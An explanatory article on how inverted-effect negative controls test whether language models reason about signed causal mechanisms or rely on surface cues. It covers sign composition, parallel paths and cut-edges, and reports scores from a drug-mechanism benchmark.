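# Do language models reason about mechanisms or follow surface cues? Inverted-effect negative controls in counterfactual tests

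## What is an inverted-effect negative control?

An inverted-effect negative control is an item in a test of causal reasoning for large language models. In these tests, a model reads about a chain of causes and must work out the final outcome. The control item contains every part of a chain that would justify the answer "yes", but one effect is reversed, so the correct answer is "no". A model that checks only whether the parts connect will still answer "yes". Researchers can use such items to find out whether a high-scoring model follows the causes or relies on something easier.

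Suppose a drug lowers the amount of an enzyme, the enzyme raises the amount of some molecule, and the molecule worsens a disease. The drug should help, because less enzyme means less of the molecule and therefore a milder disease. If we change "lowers" to "raises" and keep the other steps the same, the patient ends up with more of the molecule and a worse disease.

| Version | Drug → enzyme | Enzyme → molecule | Molecule → disease | Does the drug help? | Answer from a model that only looks for a chain |
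|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | lowers (−) | raises (+) | worsens (+) | Yes | Yes |
| First link reversed | raises (+) | raises (+) | worsens (+) | No | Yes |

A *mechanism* is a chain or network of links through which one thing affects another, as a drug affects a disease. Each link has a *direction of effect*, or sign, which is plus if the link increases what it acts on and minus if it decreases it. A *positive sample* is a test item for which the proposed conclusion holds (here, that the drug could treat the disease), and a *negative sample* is one for which it does not. The second row of the table is a negative sample made by reversing a single effect, called an inverted control for short.

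*Structure matching* means accepting an answer because a connected chain exists, without checking the directions along it. It relies on a *surface cue*, a feature of an item that tends to accompany the right answer without being the reason for it. Most published accounts of how a drug reaches a disease presumably describe drugs that work, so someone who has read many of them could do quite well by treating a complete chain as a sign that the drug works.

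For these tests, "reasoning about the mechanism" can be defined by behaviour, without any claim about what goes on inside the model. The model's answers should change when, and only when, the composed effect (the overall effect of the links taken together) changes. Reversing the first link changes the composed effect, so the answer should change. Renaming the enzyme leaves the composed effect the same, as does reversing a second link to cancel the first reversal, so in those cases the answer should stay the same. A model that always answers "yes" fails this test because it misses real changes in the effect. One that answers "no" whenever a link is unfamiliar also fails, because its answer can change when the effect hasn't. It would still get both rows of the table right, so one pair of items is weak evidence that a model reasons about the mechanism.

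*How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?* (Mohan and Karaletsos, 2025) provides the main example of such items in use, in a large test built from a database of known drug mechanisms. In one group of items, a new link connects one drug's mechanism to a disease that a different drug treats. The negative version keeps the chain but inverts the new link, for example by changing "increases abundance of" to "decreases abundance of". Mohan and Karaletsos chose their negatives to check whether a model is "simply following some syntactic cues". They call these items only negative samples. The word "control" comes from experimental science, and the comparison is useful partly because it is imperfect.

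### Negative controls in experimental science

In a laboratory, a negative control is typically a run of the experiment without the key ingredient. If the result appears anyway, something else produced it. Epidemiologists mostly observe people and cannot remove ingredients at will, so they have adapted the idea. In *Negative controls and how to use them*, Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026) credit Lipsitch and colleagues (2010) with popularising the term in epidemiology and restate their definition as two conditions. The control variable must have no causal connection with the exposure or outcome under study, and it must share the sources of bias that could distort the association between them.

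*Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) takes an example about air pollution and mortality from earlier literature. Suppose deaths rise on polluted days. A researcher can check whether pollution is also associated with deaths on the day before. Today's pollution cannot have caused yesterday's deaths, but a cold spell could affect both. If pollution is associated with the previous day's deaths, the researcher has reason to distrust its association with same-day deaths.

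Both conditions carry over to test items. The ingredient under test is the set of directions that makes the drug helpful. The sources of bias are the other features that might lead a model to answer "yes": familiar names, a chain of the usual length, and an unbroken path to the disease. An inverted control removes the first and keeps nearly all of the second. In a *random-target negative*, by contrast, the changed link leads to an entity that plays no part in the mechanism. A model can get that item right by detecting that the new entity doesn't belong in the chain, without using the directions at all. Bots and colleagues would not accept a variable with a different bias structure as a valid negative control, so by that standard the random-target negative is the weaker design.

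The analogy breaks down over the expected result. Hunter and colleagues found researchers using "negative control" for a group with no treatment, for a group on standard care and for a separate population that should not respond at all, and they prefer to sort controls into null and non-null. An ordinary negative control is null: nothing should happen. The reversed drug in the table does something, since it makes the disease worse, so the correct prediction is the opposite of the original one. The warning sign differs accordingly. An epidemiologist worries about an association that appears where there should be none, whereas here the worry is an answer that stays put when it ought to move. (A yes-or-no question blurs this somewhat, because "no" is also the right answer for a drug with no effect. Only a format with a separate option for harm can tell whether the model worked out the reversal.)

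Psychological questionnaires offer a closer relative. A scale for neuroticism might include "I worry about things" and also the reverse-keyed item "I keep my cool". An anxious person should agree with the first and disagree with the second, while someone who agrees with everything will agree with both. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, write a respondent's answer as

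x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

where m is the midpoint of the scale, θ the trait, b a bias towards one end of the scale and ε noise. The keying k is +1 for ordinary items and −1 for reversed ones. On average, then, a respondent scores θ + b on the ordinary items and 2m − θ + b on the reversed ones. The bias pushes both scores the same way and the trait pushes them apart. Across many respondents, the covariance of the two scores equals the variance of the bias minus the variance of the trait, so its sign shows which of them dominates.

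Meyer and colleagues applied this to a 300-item personality inventory. Among 20,993 people, the correlation between the two scores was strongly negative for all five traits, from −0.69 to −0.82. Among 56 language models, it was strongly positive, from +0.61 to +0.81, and five of the models answered every item with the same number. Most of the 56 were open models of modest size. The ten proprietary models showed the pattern less strongly but were still far outside the human range. On a questionnaire with no reversed items, many of these models would have seemed to have a stable personality. In an inverted pair, structure matching acts like b, because it pushes both answers towards "yes" while the mechanism pushes them in opposite directions.

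Controls can also mislead. *Negative controls*, a paper on the caveats of the epidemiological method, notes that a suspicious association may come from measurement error rather than the bias the researcher had in mind, and that two opposing biases can cancel and produce a falsely reassuring null result. Test items for language models have the same weakness. A model may get an inverted control wrong because it misread the prompt, or right because the word "decreases" happened to steer it away from the wrong answer.

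### Earlier tests for shortcuts

Inverted controls come from a line of work that began with much weaker models. Much of it concerned natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The task should be impossible without the premise, but the classifier was correct on 67% of the items in SNLI, a standard dataset. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 34%. On a second dataset, MultiNLI, the classifier was correct on about 53%.

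When asked for a contradiction, the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses often used "nobody", "never" or "nothing". This pattern is an *artifact*, an unintended feature of a dataset that predicts the correct answer. Gururangan and colleagues pointed out that deleting the items with artifacts does not fix the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a sign of the other two labels. They thought it might be better to balance artifacts across the labels.

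Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, used a similar control for a different task, in which a model picks the assumption that connects a reason to a claim. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 77% in its best run, three points below untrained people. It also reached 71% when given only the candidate assumptions, without the reason or the claim. Niven and Kao then added a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct choice switched, so that any cue in the assumptions pointed to the wrong answer as often as to the right one. BERT's best score fell to 53%, where guessing gives 50%. Inverted controls do the same for causal chains, by pairing a complete chain with "no" as well as "yes".

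The closest precedent in form is probably the test set in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", but "The actor was paid by the judge" does not, although it contains the same words. The test set has thousands of such items, and a model that relies on word overlap will fail on half of them. All four models tested were nearly perfect where this shortcut gave the right answer and mostly scored below 10% where it did not. BERT scored 0% on items that simply swapped subject and object. A score that far below chance is more informative than a mediocre one, because guessing would not produce it.

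*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) generalized the practice. Experts make small edits to existing test items that keep the artifacts but typically change the correct answer. Across ten datasets, performance dropped by up to 25%. Adversarial examples do almost the opposite, since their edits change the model's answer but not the correct one. The paper also describes a limit that applies to inverted controls. Failure on a contrast set shows that a model's decision boundary is wrong, but success cannot confirm that the boundary is correct, because nobody can write every possible edit.

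After chatbots arrived, researchers began testing models by altering the rules of a whole task. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues; preprint 2023, conference paper 2024) tested GPT-4 and three other models on altered versions of eleven tasks, such as adding in base 9 and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. It also checked that the models had understood the new rules. The models mostly beat chance under the altered rules but did consistently worse than under the usual ones.

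All these scores are out of date and don't show how models perform in 2026. The methods are less dated, and *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still uses a model that sees only the hypothesis, much like those used in 2018.

### Interventions and counterfactuals

Wu and colleagues called their altered tasks "counterfactual", meaning only that the tasks varied the default conditions. Others use the word about as broadly. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) wrote 220 open-ended what-if questions and used "counterfactual reasoning" to mean explaining the consequences of altered conditions. The word has a narrower meaning in the theory of causation. Judea Pearl, who did much to create that theory, distinguishes three levels of causal question: which things occur together, what would happen if someone intervened,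 and what would have happened if something had been different in a case that has already occurred. Only questions at the third level are counterfactual in the strict sense.

*Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) includes a word problem that shows how a counterfactual differs from an intervention. Ravi orders catering trays at $68 each, with 14% off the trays and an unstated service fee per tray. Six trays cost $353.88, and the solver must work out what eleven would have cost. The six discounted trays come to $350.88, which leaves $3.00 in fees, or $0.50 a tray. Eleven trays would therefore have cost $643.28 plus $5.50, or $648.78. The solver has to infer the hidden fee from the observed bill (abduction), then change the order, then predict the new total. If the problem states the fee, the solver can skip the first step, and the question is only about an intervention.

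That first step makes a large difference to scores. Vashishtha and colleagues report accuracy drops of 25 to 40% from the interventional to the counterfactual versions of their problems, even for strong models of the time such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet. On the word problems, GPT-4o fell from 93.1% to 68.6%. They argue that many tests described as counterfactual leave out abduction and so overestimate models' counterfactual reasoning. One of their examples is base-9 addition, which states the base and leaves nothing hidden to infer. They acknowledge that many of the researchers behind such tests never meant "counterfactual" in its causal sense. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) is more critical, and describes a supposed counterfactual without proper abduction as "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

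By this standard the drug items are interventions. In each prompt, a drug or protein acts in a new way in certain patients, and the model must work out what follows for the treatment. It may have to recall the rest of the mechanism, but it does not have to infer a hidden quantity from an outcome that has already occurred. Mohan and Karaletsos describe their task as a form of abductive reasoning, but they mean searching for a mechanism that would support the claim that a drug treats a disease, which differs from recovering Ravi's service fee. This does not weaken an inverted control, which tests whether a model keeps track of directions, not whether it can reason backwards from an outcome.

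## How does inverting one link change what a mechanism predicts?

Reversing one link of a simple chain reverses the effect of the whole chain. Write a plus link as +1 and a minus link as −1. The overall effect is then the product of the signs:

overall effect = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

Two negative links cancel, so the direction of the overall effect depends on whether the number of negative links is odd or even. If it is odd, more of the first thing in the chain means less of the last, so a drug linked to a disease by such a chain reduces the disease. Biologists use the same rule for signals inside cells. *Modeling approaches for qualitative and semi-quantitative analysis of cellular signaling networks* (Samaga and Klamt, 2013) calls a path negative if it contains an odd number of negative edges and positive otherwise.

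The table applies the rule to the drug from the opening example, which lowers an enzyme that raises a harmful molecule.

| Links reversed | Drug → enzyme | Enzyme → molecule | Molecule → disease | Product | Disease becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | − | + | + | − | milder |
| First | + | + | + | + | worse |
| Second | − | − | + | + | worse |
| First and second | + | − | + | − | milder |
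| All three | + | − | − | + | worse |

Reversing either of the first two links turns a helpful drug into a harmful one, and reversing both restores the original effect. In the double inversion, the drug raises the enzyme, but the enzyme now lowers the molecule, so the patient still has less of the molecule. A model that answers "no" whenever a link is reversed will get the single inversions right and the double inversion wrong.

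Three links allow eight patterns of signs, of which four help the patient and four do harm. If a test used all eight equally often, a model would have to use every link, because the third could make the outcome good or bad whatever the signs of the other two. Real tests are less demanding because they start from drugs that work and usually reverse only one link.

The sign of a single link also depends on how the author names things. If "the enzyme" becomes "a shortage of the enzyme," the original drug increases the shortage, and the shortage lowers the level of the molecule. Both signs flip, although the biology is the same. The product is still negative because renaming something in the middle of a chain this way always changes two signs.

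### WIQA

*WIQA* (Tandon, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2019) applies the rule in a large test for language models. Crowd workers read short paragraphs about processes such as beach erosion and supplied the contents of 2,107 influence graphs. Each node in a graph is a change, such as "the wind is blowing harder", and each edge has a sign. A question asks whether one change results in another, and the possible answers are "correct", "opposite" and "no effect". Tandon and colleagues set the answer by multiplying the signs along a path of one to three edges. A positive product gives "correct" and a negative one gives "opposite".

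The "no effect" questions are about how changes taken from other paragraphs would affect the process at hand. One example is whether more wildfires result in more erosion by the ocean. The whole set has 40,695 questions, and the answer to about a third of them is "no effect".

WIQA thus contained both reversed and irrelevant items six years before the drug-mechanism test. But its reversed items are not quite inverted controls, because nobody altered a mechanism. For example, the ocean erodes the beach in the usual way, and the answer is "opposite" because the question starts from calm weather or because some link really is negative. A model that remembers that calm seas do little damage can answer without combining any links. There are also few reversals in the middle of a process. Rajagopal, Tandon and colleagues (2020) point out in *What-if I ask you to explain* that the explanations accompanying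 the questions assume that more of an early step in a paragraph means more of the later steps. In those explanations, a reversal can therefore occur only where the outside change connects to the paragraph or where the paragraph connects to the final outcome.

The best model in 2019, a version of BERT trained on WIQA questions, scored 73.8%, against 96.3% for people. It was right on 89% of the "no effect" questions, 80% of those about changes mentioned in the paragraph and 56% of those about relevant outside changes. When Tandon and colleagues removed the paragraph, accuracy fell only to 84% on the "no effect" questions, but to 60% and 44% on the other two types. Presumably BERT could tell from the question alone that wildfires and waves have little to do with each other. This is direct evidence that irrelevant items are easier to get right for the wrong reason, which is the worry about random-target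 negatives.

Some later studies using WIQA dropped the irrelevant items. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning*, excluded them because changes unconnected to the original causal chain reveal little about causal reasoning. They kept a sample of 212 questions and reworded them to reduce ambiguity. Lan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Causal-Audit*, also used 212 directional questions, without the paragraphs, and asked only whether an outcome becomes more or less likely. Three small open models did badly when they answered directly, with Llama-3.1-8B scoring 56%, Ministral-3-8B 44% and Mistral-7B 31%, where guessing would give about 50%. Chance is very unlikely to explain a score of 31% on 212 two-way questions, so Mistral-7B may have been following a cue that led it to the wrong answer, though errors in processing its answers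 could produce the same result.

Without the irrelevant items, though, a test cannot detect a model that assigns a direction to any two events, related or not.

### Parallel paths

Most mechanisms branch, and multiplication alone cannot combine the branches. Wellman's *Fundamental concepts of qualitative probabilistic networks* (1990) introduced the standard treatment, a network in which each arrow carries a sign but no number. A plus means that higher values of one variable make higher values of the next more likely. Signs along a chain multiply, as before, while the signs of parallel chains add. Two positive paths give a positive effect, two negative paths give a negative one, and a positive and a negative path give "?", meaning the signs do not determine the direction.

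In *Zooming in on Trade-offs in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks*, Renooij, van der Gaag and colleagues illustrate this with what they call a fragment of fictitious medical knowledge about antibiotics and diarrhoea. Antibiotics cure typhoid fever, which causes diarrhoea, so this path is negative. They also disturb the bacteria in the gut, which can itself cause diarrhoea, so the other path is positive. Whether antibiotics make diarrhoea more or less likely depends on the sizes of the two effects. Suppose treatment lowers the risk by 30 percentage points through the first path and raises it by 10 through the second. The overall risk falls. If the first path lowered the risk by only 5 points, the overall risk would rise, even though the signs of both paths would be the same.

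A "?" means the direction of an effect is unknown, which is different from "no effect". It tends to spread, because multiplying it by a plus or a minus gives another "?". *Incremental Tradeoff Resolution in Qualitative Probabilistic Networks* (2013) describes two ways a "?" can arise. Either the relationship is ambiguous, for example because it depends on context, or somebody discarded the numbers that would have settled it. Test authors usually face the second problem, since databases of mechanisms record the directions of effects far more often than their sizes.

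When a mechanism has parallel paths, inverting one link can make the overall effect ambiguous instead of reversing it. Suppose a drug lowers two enzymes, and each enzyme raises the same harmful molecule. Both paths help the patient. If the link from the drug to the first enzyme is inverted, one path harms the patient and the other still helps, so the overall sign is "?". A model that replies "it may still help" would be giving a reasonable answer, but an answer key that requires "no" would mark it wrong. Inverting one link can also make an ambiguous question clear. In the diarrhoea example, both paths would be negative if antibiotics protected the gut bacteria.

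Opposing paths between two nodes can be common in real biology. *Dynamics of DNA Damage Induced Pathways to Cancer* (Tian, Rajendran and colleagues, 2013) describes a network of 206 nodes around p53, a protein that suppresses tumours, and classifies the effect of every node on every node, including itself. Of the 42,436 ordered pairs, 18,968 had an effect, and 16,540 of those (87%) had both positive and negative paths. For example, the protein ATM activates the protein CHEK2 directly, but it also activates p53, which inhibits MYC, which activates E2F1, which activates CHEK2. The longer path has one negative link, so it works against the direct one.

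This network is probably an extreme case, because p53 is unusually well connected, with a part in 225 of the 738 interactions. The records behind a drug test are much smaller, and curators wrote each one to explain a single therapeutic effect. Ambiguity should be rarer in these records, though the biology in patients may be no less ambiguous.

Some methods force an answer when paths conflict. The method in *Assessing statistical significance in causal graphs* follows only the shortest path between two nodes, which for ATM and CHEK2 would give activation. Lan and colleagues keep several paths, weight each one and compare the total weight for "more" with the total for "less". If the evidence is weak or conflicting, a language model that has seen the paths makes the final choice. The three small models scored between 60% and 68% on the WIQA questions with this system, so it helps. But the weights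 come largely from a language model's confidence that each link holds and don't measure how strong the link is, so a well-established path with a tiny effect could outweigh a doubtful one with a large effect. That may be acceptable in a system that has to answer, but it is a poor basis for an answer key.

### Feedback, dose and missing links

When a path touches a negative feedback loop, the signs of its links predict only the initial response, and the eventual level could be higher, lower or the same. In Samaga and Klamt's example of a growth-factor network, the protein SOS activates Ras, Ras activates ERK, and ERK inhibits SOS. More SOS initially raises ERK, but the extra ERK then lowers SOS. In the p53 network, only 88 pairs had an effect with a consistent sign and no negative loop along the way.

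Reversing a link inside a feedback loop changes the type of loop as well as the direction of one effect. If ERK activated SOS instead of inhibiting it, the loop would be positive, and positive loops can make a system jump between two stable states. Test designers mostly avoid this issue by excluding loops. Rajagopal and colleagues note that WIQA flattened its cyclic processes, and the curators of DrugMechDB, the database behind the drug-mechanism test, allow no cycles in their graphs.

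Dose can determine whether an effect has a sign at all. *Properties of Monotonic Effects on Directed Acyclic Graphs* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2009) counts one variable's effect on another as positive only if raising the first never lowers the second, whatever the values of the second variable's other causes. So if a vitamin helps people who lack it but poisons people who take too much, its effect on health has no sign. The paper also leaves the sign of a path undefined if any of its links lacks a sign. A link without a sign can't be inverted in any clear sense because it has no direction to reverse.

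Thresholds do less damage to predictions based on a link's sign. The definition of a positive effect in *Causal Diagrams* explicitly allows the outcome to stay unchanged over part of the cause's range. In an example from Samaga and Klamt, frog egg cells respond to the hormone progesterone by maturing completely or not at all. The link is still positive, but a small increase in the hormone may do nothing. A sign is therefore enough to answer "could this drug make the disease worse?" but not "will it?", and a carefully worded test item uses only the first question.

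All of this assumes that the graph includes the links that matter, but drugs can act through pathways it leaves out. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced ventricular arrhythmias, a kind of irregular heartbeat associated with cardiac death. Minus times plus is minus, so the graph predicts fewer deaths. Regulators approved the drug, but later trials found that it significantly increased the risk of cardiac death. Similarly, the diabetes drug rosiglitazone improved blood glucose as intended, but *Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that later research associated it with more hospital admissions for heart failure.

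The answer key for a test item is therefore correct relative to the recorded graph, but may not be correct beyond it. Mohan and Karaletsos found this problem in some of their items. A model's answer cited other pathways from a drug to the disease that the altered link did not block, and a web search confirmed that these pathways exist. Supplying the mechanism in the prompt and asking for an answer based on it alone can reduce this risk, but the item then no longer tests whether the model can recall the mechanism.

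### Why the choice of link matters

Reversing a *cut-edge* solves the problem of parallel paths within the recorded graph. A cut-edge is a link whose removal disconnects the start of the mechanism from the end. Every path from the drug to the disease must pass through it, so reversing it reverses them all.

In the earlier example, a drug lowers two enzymes that both raise the same molecule. If that molecule increases inflammation, which worsens the disease, the drug helps through both paths. The link from the drug to the first enzyme is not a cut-edge, because the drug can still affect the disease through the second. The link from the molecule to inflammation is a cut-edge, because both paths pass through it. Inverting this link, so that the molecule reduces inflammation, changes both paths from helpful to harmful. The predicted effect is then harmful rather than "?", whichever enzyme matters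 more.

Let U be the combined effect of everything before the cut-edge, s the sign of the cut-edge, and D the combined effect of everything after it. The overall effect is U × s × D, so changing s to −s reverses the overall effect. But if U is "?", the result is "?" both before and after the inversion. Suppose we extend the antibiotics example with a link from diarrhoea to dehydration. That link is a cut-edge for the effect of antibiotics on dehydration, but reversing it leaves the overall effect as "?" because the conflict arises earlier in the graph. An author therefore needs both a cut-edge and a mechanism whose original effect is clear.

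Renooij and colleagues apply a version of the same idea to nodes. An *articulation node* is one whose removal splits the network into pieces, and every path between the variables of interest passes through all such nodes. Their algorithm uses these nodes to find where an ambiguity begins, so that simple multiplication can resume in the rest of the network. A test author could use the same search to find which part of a mechanism is safe to edit.

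Some mechanisms have no cut-edge. In Samaga and Klamt's network, stopping growth factors from activating the protein Akt at the receptor level requires blocking three different receptor pairs. They describe methods for finding *minimal cut sets*, groups of components or links that together interrupt all the paths and contain nothing superfluous. An author could reverse a whole set of links, provided that each path contains an odd number of them. But the item would then have several reversed effects, and a wrong answer would be harder to interpret. It seems better to choose a link further along or a different mechanism.

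Adding a link can be simpler than altering one. If an author joins two mechanisms that share nothing else, the new link is the only connection between the first drug and the second disease, so it is automatically a cut-edge.

### How to build an inverted control

The following procedure combines these requirements. It applies to any field with signed mechanisms, and the drug examples are only for illustration.

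1. **Choose the mechanism.** Every recorded path from start to end should have the same overall sign. Avoid mechanisms with negative feedback, and avoid links whose direction depends on the dose.

2. **Choose the link.** It should be a cut-edge, and its label should have a clear opposite. "Increases activity of" has one and "located in" does not. This step can require judgement, since DrugMechDB uses 66 labels for its links and gives no formal definitions of them.

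3. **Reverse the label.** "Negatively regulates" becomes "positively regulates", for example. Keep the names, the order of the links and the rest of the wording the same, so that the two versions differ only in the direction of one effect.

4. **Recompute the effect.** Multiply the signs along each path from start to end, and then combine the paths. Do this from scratch. It is tempting to assume that the answer must be the opposite of the original one, but the point of the step is to catch the cases in which it isn't.

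5. **Discard ambiguous cases.** Drop the item if the result is "?" or undefined, or if an informed reader could defend two of the available answers.

6. **Check the result.** A simulator, meaning a program that follows the signs through the graph, can find mistakes in the reversal and the arithmetic. Mohan and Karaletsos used one to validate their added and inverted links. It cannot find a path that the graph leaves out, so an expert should look at least at a sample. WIQA relied on non-experts for this step: five crowd workers answered each question in the test portion, and Tandon and colleagues kept the 88% on which at least three agreed.

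An author can then produce the double inversion with little extra work by reversing a second cut-edge and repeating steps 4 to 6. The second link also has to lie on every path, because otherwise the two reversals cancel on some paths but not others, and the parallel-path problem returns.

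## What did the drug-mechanism test find?

Mohan and Karaletsos, of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, published their 6,000 items about altered drug mechanisms in November 2025. A third are inverted controls. When five language models had to recall the mechanisms themselves, four got fewer inverted controls right than corresponding valid items. Even with the mechanisms in the prompt, GPT-4o could barely tell reversed chains from valid ones on some items.

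Yet Mohan and Karaletsos concluded that most models do better on negative samples than on positive ones. Both statements are true of the same data because the overall averages combine inverted controls with random-target negatives, on which most of the models scored higher.

### The database

The items start from records in DrugMechDB, each a graph of links from one drug to one disease. Curators wrote the records mainly from descriptions in two drug references, DrugBank and Inxight Drugs, and left out papers reporting new experiments to keep only well-established information (Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tanska and colleagues, 2023, *DrugMechDB*). The 2023 release covers 4,583 uses of 1,580 drugs. Mohan and Karaletsos count 4,664 drug-disease pairs in the copy they used.

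The curators simplified the records by removing details that added little to the explanation and merging runs of related steps into one. A record can branch if a drug acts in several ways at once, but it isn't guaranteed to include every branch. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues advise users to assess individual records critically, because the literature may describe several possible mechanisms and the curators may have made mistakes. They also compared the database with a larger network built from 18 sources, which contained about 29% of the database's 10,184 distinct associations. That is far more overlap than chance would produce, but the comparison leaves most of the associations unchecked.

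These limits do little harm when researchers use the database for its original purpose, training and checking methods that look for new uses of old drugs. One good explanation per drug is enough for that, but not for a test item based on the claim that a drug has stopped working.

Mohan and Karaletsos first tested whether GPT-4o could describe the unaltered mechanisms, using 1,000 drug-disease pairs from the database and 1,000 negative pairs. In half of the negatives, patients with the disease should avoid the drug. In the other half, a separate database lists no direct relationship between the drug and the disease. GPT-4o returned a mechanism for 85% of the real pairs and correctly returned none for 98% of the negatives. Only 37% of the intermediate steps in its mechanisms matched those in the original database, but 90% of the links between matching steps were in the right order. Mohan and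 Karaletsos take this to mean that GPT-4o was mostly describing the same mechanisms in different terms.

They also tried replacing the disease's name with a description based on the entities next to it in the record. Accuracy on the real pairs rose slightly, to 89%, and half of the intermediate steps now matched. Presumably the description gave a clue to which version of the mechanism they wanted. Hiding a disease was also difficult, since GPT-4o recognised the disease when they used a description from MONDO, a standard catalogue of diseases.

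### Three ways to alter a mechanism

Each altered item describes patients who have an unusual combination of symptoms and are taking an experimental drug. In these patients, two entities are observed to interact in a new way. The model must then judge whether an existing drug would help them. Real drugs do change interactions in the body, so a model can accept the observation without contradicting known biology.

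The items fall into three families.

| Family | Positive sample | Correct answer | Negative sample | Correct answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-Link | A new link gives a drug a route to treating another disease | A mechanism | The new link has the opposite direction of effect | No mechanism | 4,000 |
| Delete-Link | A link that the mechanism depends on stops working | Fully Blocked | A link to an unrelated protein stops working | No Effect | 1,000 |
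| Invert-Link | A link that the mechanism depends on reverses | Contra-indicated or Fully Blocked | A new interaction leads to an unrelated protein | No Effect | 1,000 |

Add-Link joins the mechanisms of two drugs. In one example, the new link starts at GABBR1, a protein that the drug acamprosate acts on, and leads into the mechanism of a drug for hypertension. Acamprosate should now treat hypertension through a chain of five links. The model has to say whether the drug might treat the disease and, if so, describe how.

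Delete-Link and Invert-Link start from a single mechanism and alter a cut-edge, a link that every path from drug to disease passes through. Their negative samples are random-target negatives, which leave the drug working as before. In both families, the model explains its reasoning and then picks one of four answers: "No Effect" (the drug still works), "Partially Blocked" (it has lost one mechanism but has others), "Fully Blocked" (it no longer works), or "Contra-indicated" (it could make the disease worse).

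Invert-Link uses reversed links as its positive samples and, despite its name, contains no inverted controls. A model can get these samples right by assuming that any change to an important link stops the drug from working. It doesn't need to work out what the reversal does, especially as "Fully Blocked" counts as correct. The other accepted answer, for harm, could have shown which models worked out the reversal's effect, but Mohan and Karaletsos report the two answers together.

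Half of the items in every family are *surface* counterfactuals, in which the altered link starts at the drug named in the question. The rest are *deep* counterfactuals, in which the altered link starts at an interior step, as with acamprosate and GABBR1, so the model has to work out how the drug is connected to that link. Each item comes in a *closed* setting, where the prompt includes the relevant records (both mechanisms, for Add-Link), and an *open* setting, where the model has to recall them.

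Mohan and Karaletsos checked the added and reversed links with their simulator, which follows only the recorded graph. They tested four models from OpenAI and one from Alibaba. GPT-4o (August 2024) answers directly. The other OpenAI models, o3-mini (January 2025), o3 and o4-mini (both April 2025), are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. So is Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, a small open model tested in its "thinking" version (July 2025). The OpenAI scores are averages over five runs, which differed very little. They ran Qwen3-4B only once, for lack of time. Repeated runs do not add items to the sample, so even the averaged scores have a standard error of up to about 1.6 percentage points for the Add-Link groups, which have 1,000 items each, and up to about 3 points for the other groups, which have 250 each.

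### Scores on the inverted controls

The table gives the percentage of Add-Link items that each model answered correctly.

| Setting | Link | Sample | GPT-4o | o3 | o3-mini | o4-mini | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Surface | Positive | 81.2 | 98.7 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 95.5 |
| Open | Surface | Inverted | 92.7 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 84.4 | 89.2 |
| Open | Deep | Positive | 47.8 | 98.4 | 91.1 | 96.1 | 86.0 |
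| Open | Deep | Inverted | 44.1 | 62.7 | 53.6 | 70.4 | 64.8 |
| Closed | Surface | Positive | 99.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.7 |
| Closed | Surface | Inverted | 92.3 | 90.8 | 99.7 | 96.7 | 99.2 |
| Closed | Deep | Positive | 82.2 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 98.2 |
| Closed | Deep | Inverted | 21.7 | 91.2 | 82.9 | 97.3 | 92.0 |

(For Qwen3-4B on closed surface positives, Mohan and Karaletsos give 98.7% in one place and 99.7% in another. Nothing below depends on which is right.)

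GPT-4o's scores on deep items in the closed setting are the study's best evidence of structure matching. It was right about 82.2% of the valid chains and 21.7% of the reversed ones, which means it proposed a mechanism for 82% of the chains that worked and 78% of those that didn't. The reversal made almost no difference to its answers. GPT-4o could read a reversed link, since it got 92.3% of the surface items right in the same setting, but it went wrong when it had to combine that link with the steps before it.

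Careless arithmetic is a poor explanation for this. If GPT-4o had lost track of the minus signs between the drug and the new link, it would have rejected many valid chains as well as accepting many reversed ones, but it rejected only 18% of the valid ones.

Including the mechanisms in the prompt even lowered GPT-4o's score on the deep inverted controls. Without them, it got 44.1% right, about twice as many as with them. On the valid chains, including the mechanisms raised its score from 47.8% to 82.2%. So the extra information mostly made GPT-4o more likely to say that the drug would work, whether or not that was true. A model that looks for a complete chain would behave this way, because the chain is easier to find when both halves are in the prompt.

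The reasoning models did far better in the closed setting, scoring 83% to 97% on the deep inverted controls. When they had the facts, they usually followed the directions of the effects. In the open setting, their scores fell to between 54% and 70%. o3-mini had the widest gap, scoring 91.1% on valid deep chains and 53.6% on reversed ones. o3's gap was nearly as wide, with scores of 98.4% and 62.7%.

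Poor recall clearly explains some of o3's errors, because o3 recovered to 91.2% when the prompt supplied the mechanisms. But it seems unlikely to explain all of them. If o3 had only misremembered the direction of a link now and then, it should have rejected valid chains about as often as it accepted reversed ones. Instead, it rejected 1.6% of the valid chains and accepted 37% of the reversed ones. Perhaps o3 filled the gaps in its memory with whatever links would make the drug work. Asking for a mechanism encourages this to some extent.

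The open-setting results are also less exact than they look, because an answer to a positive sample counts as correct if it contains any mechanism, not just the intended one. In that setting, between 8% and 29% of the mechanisms models returned for positive samples shared no intermediate step with the reference. Some of these may be real alternatives and others may be nonsense. The closed setting had no such mechanisms, so the problem does not affect GPT-4o's 21.7%.

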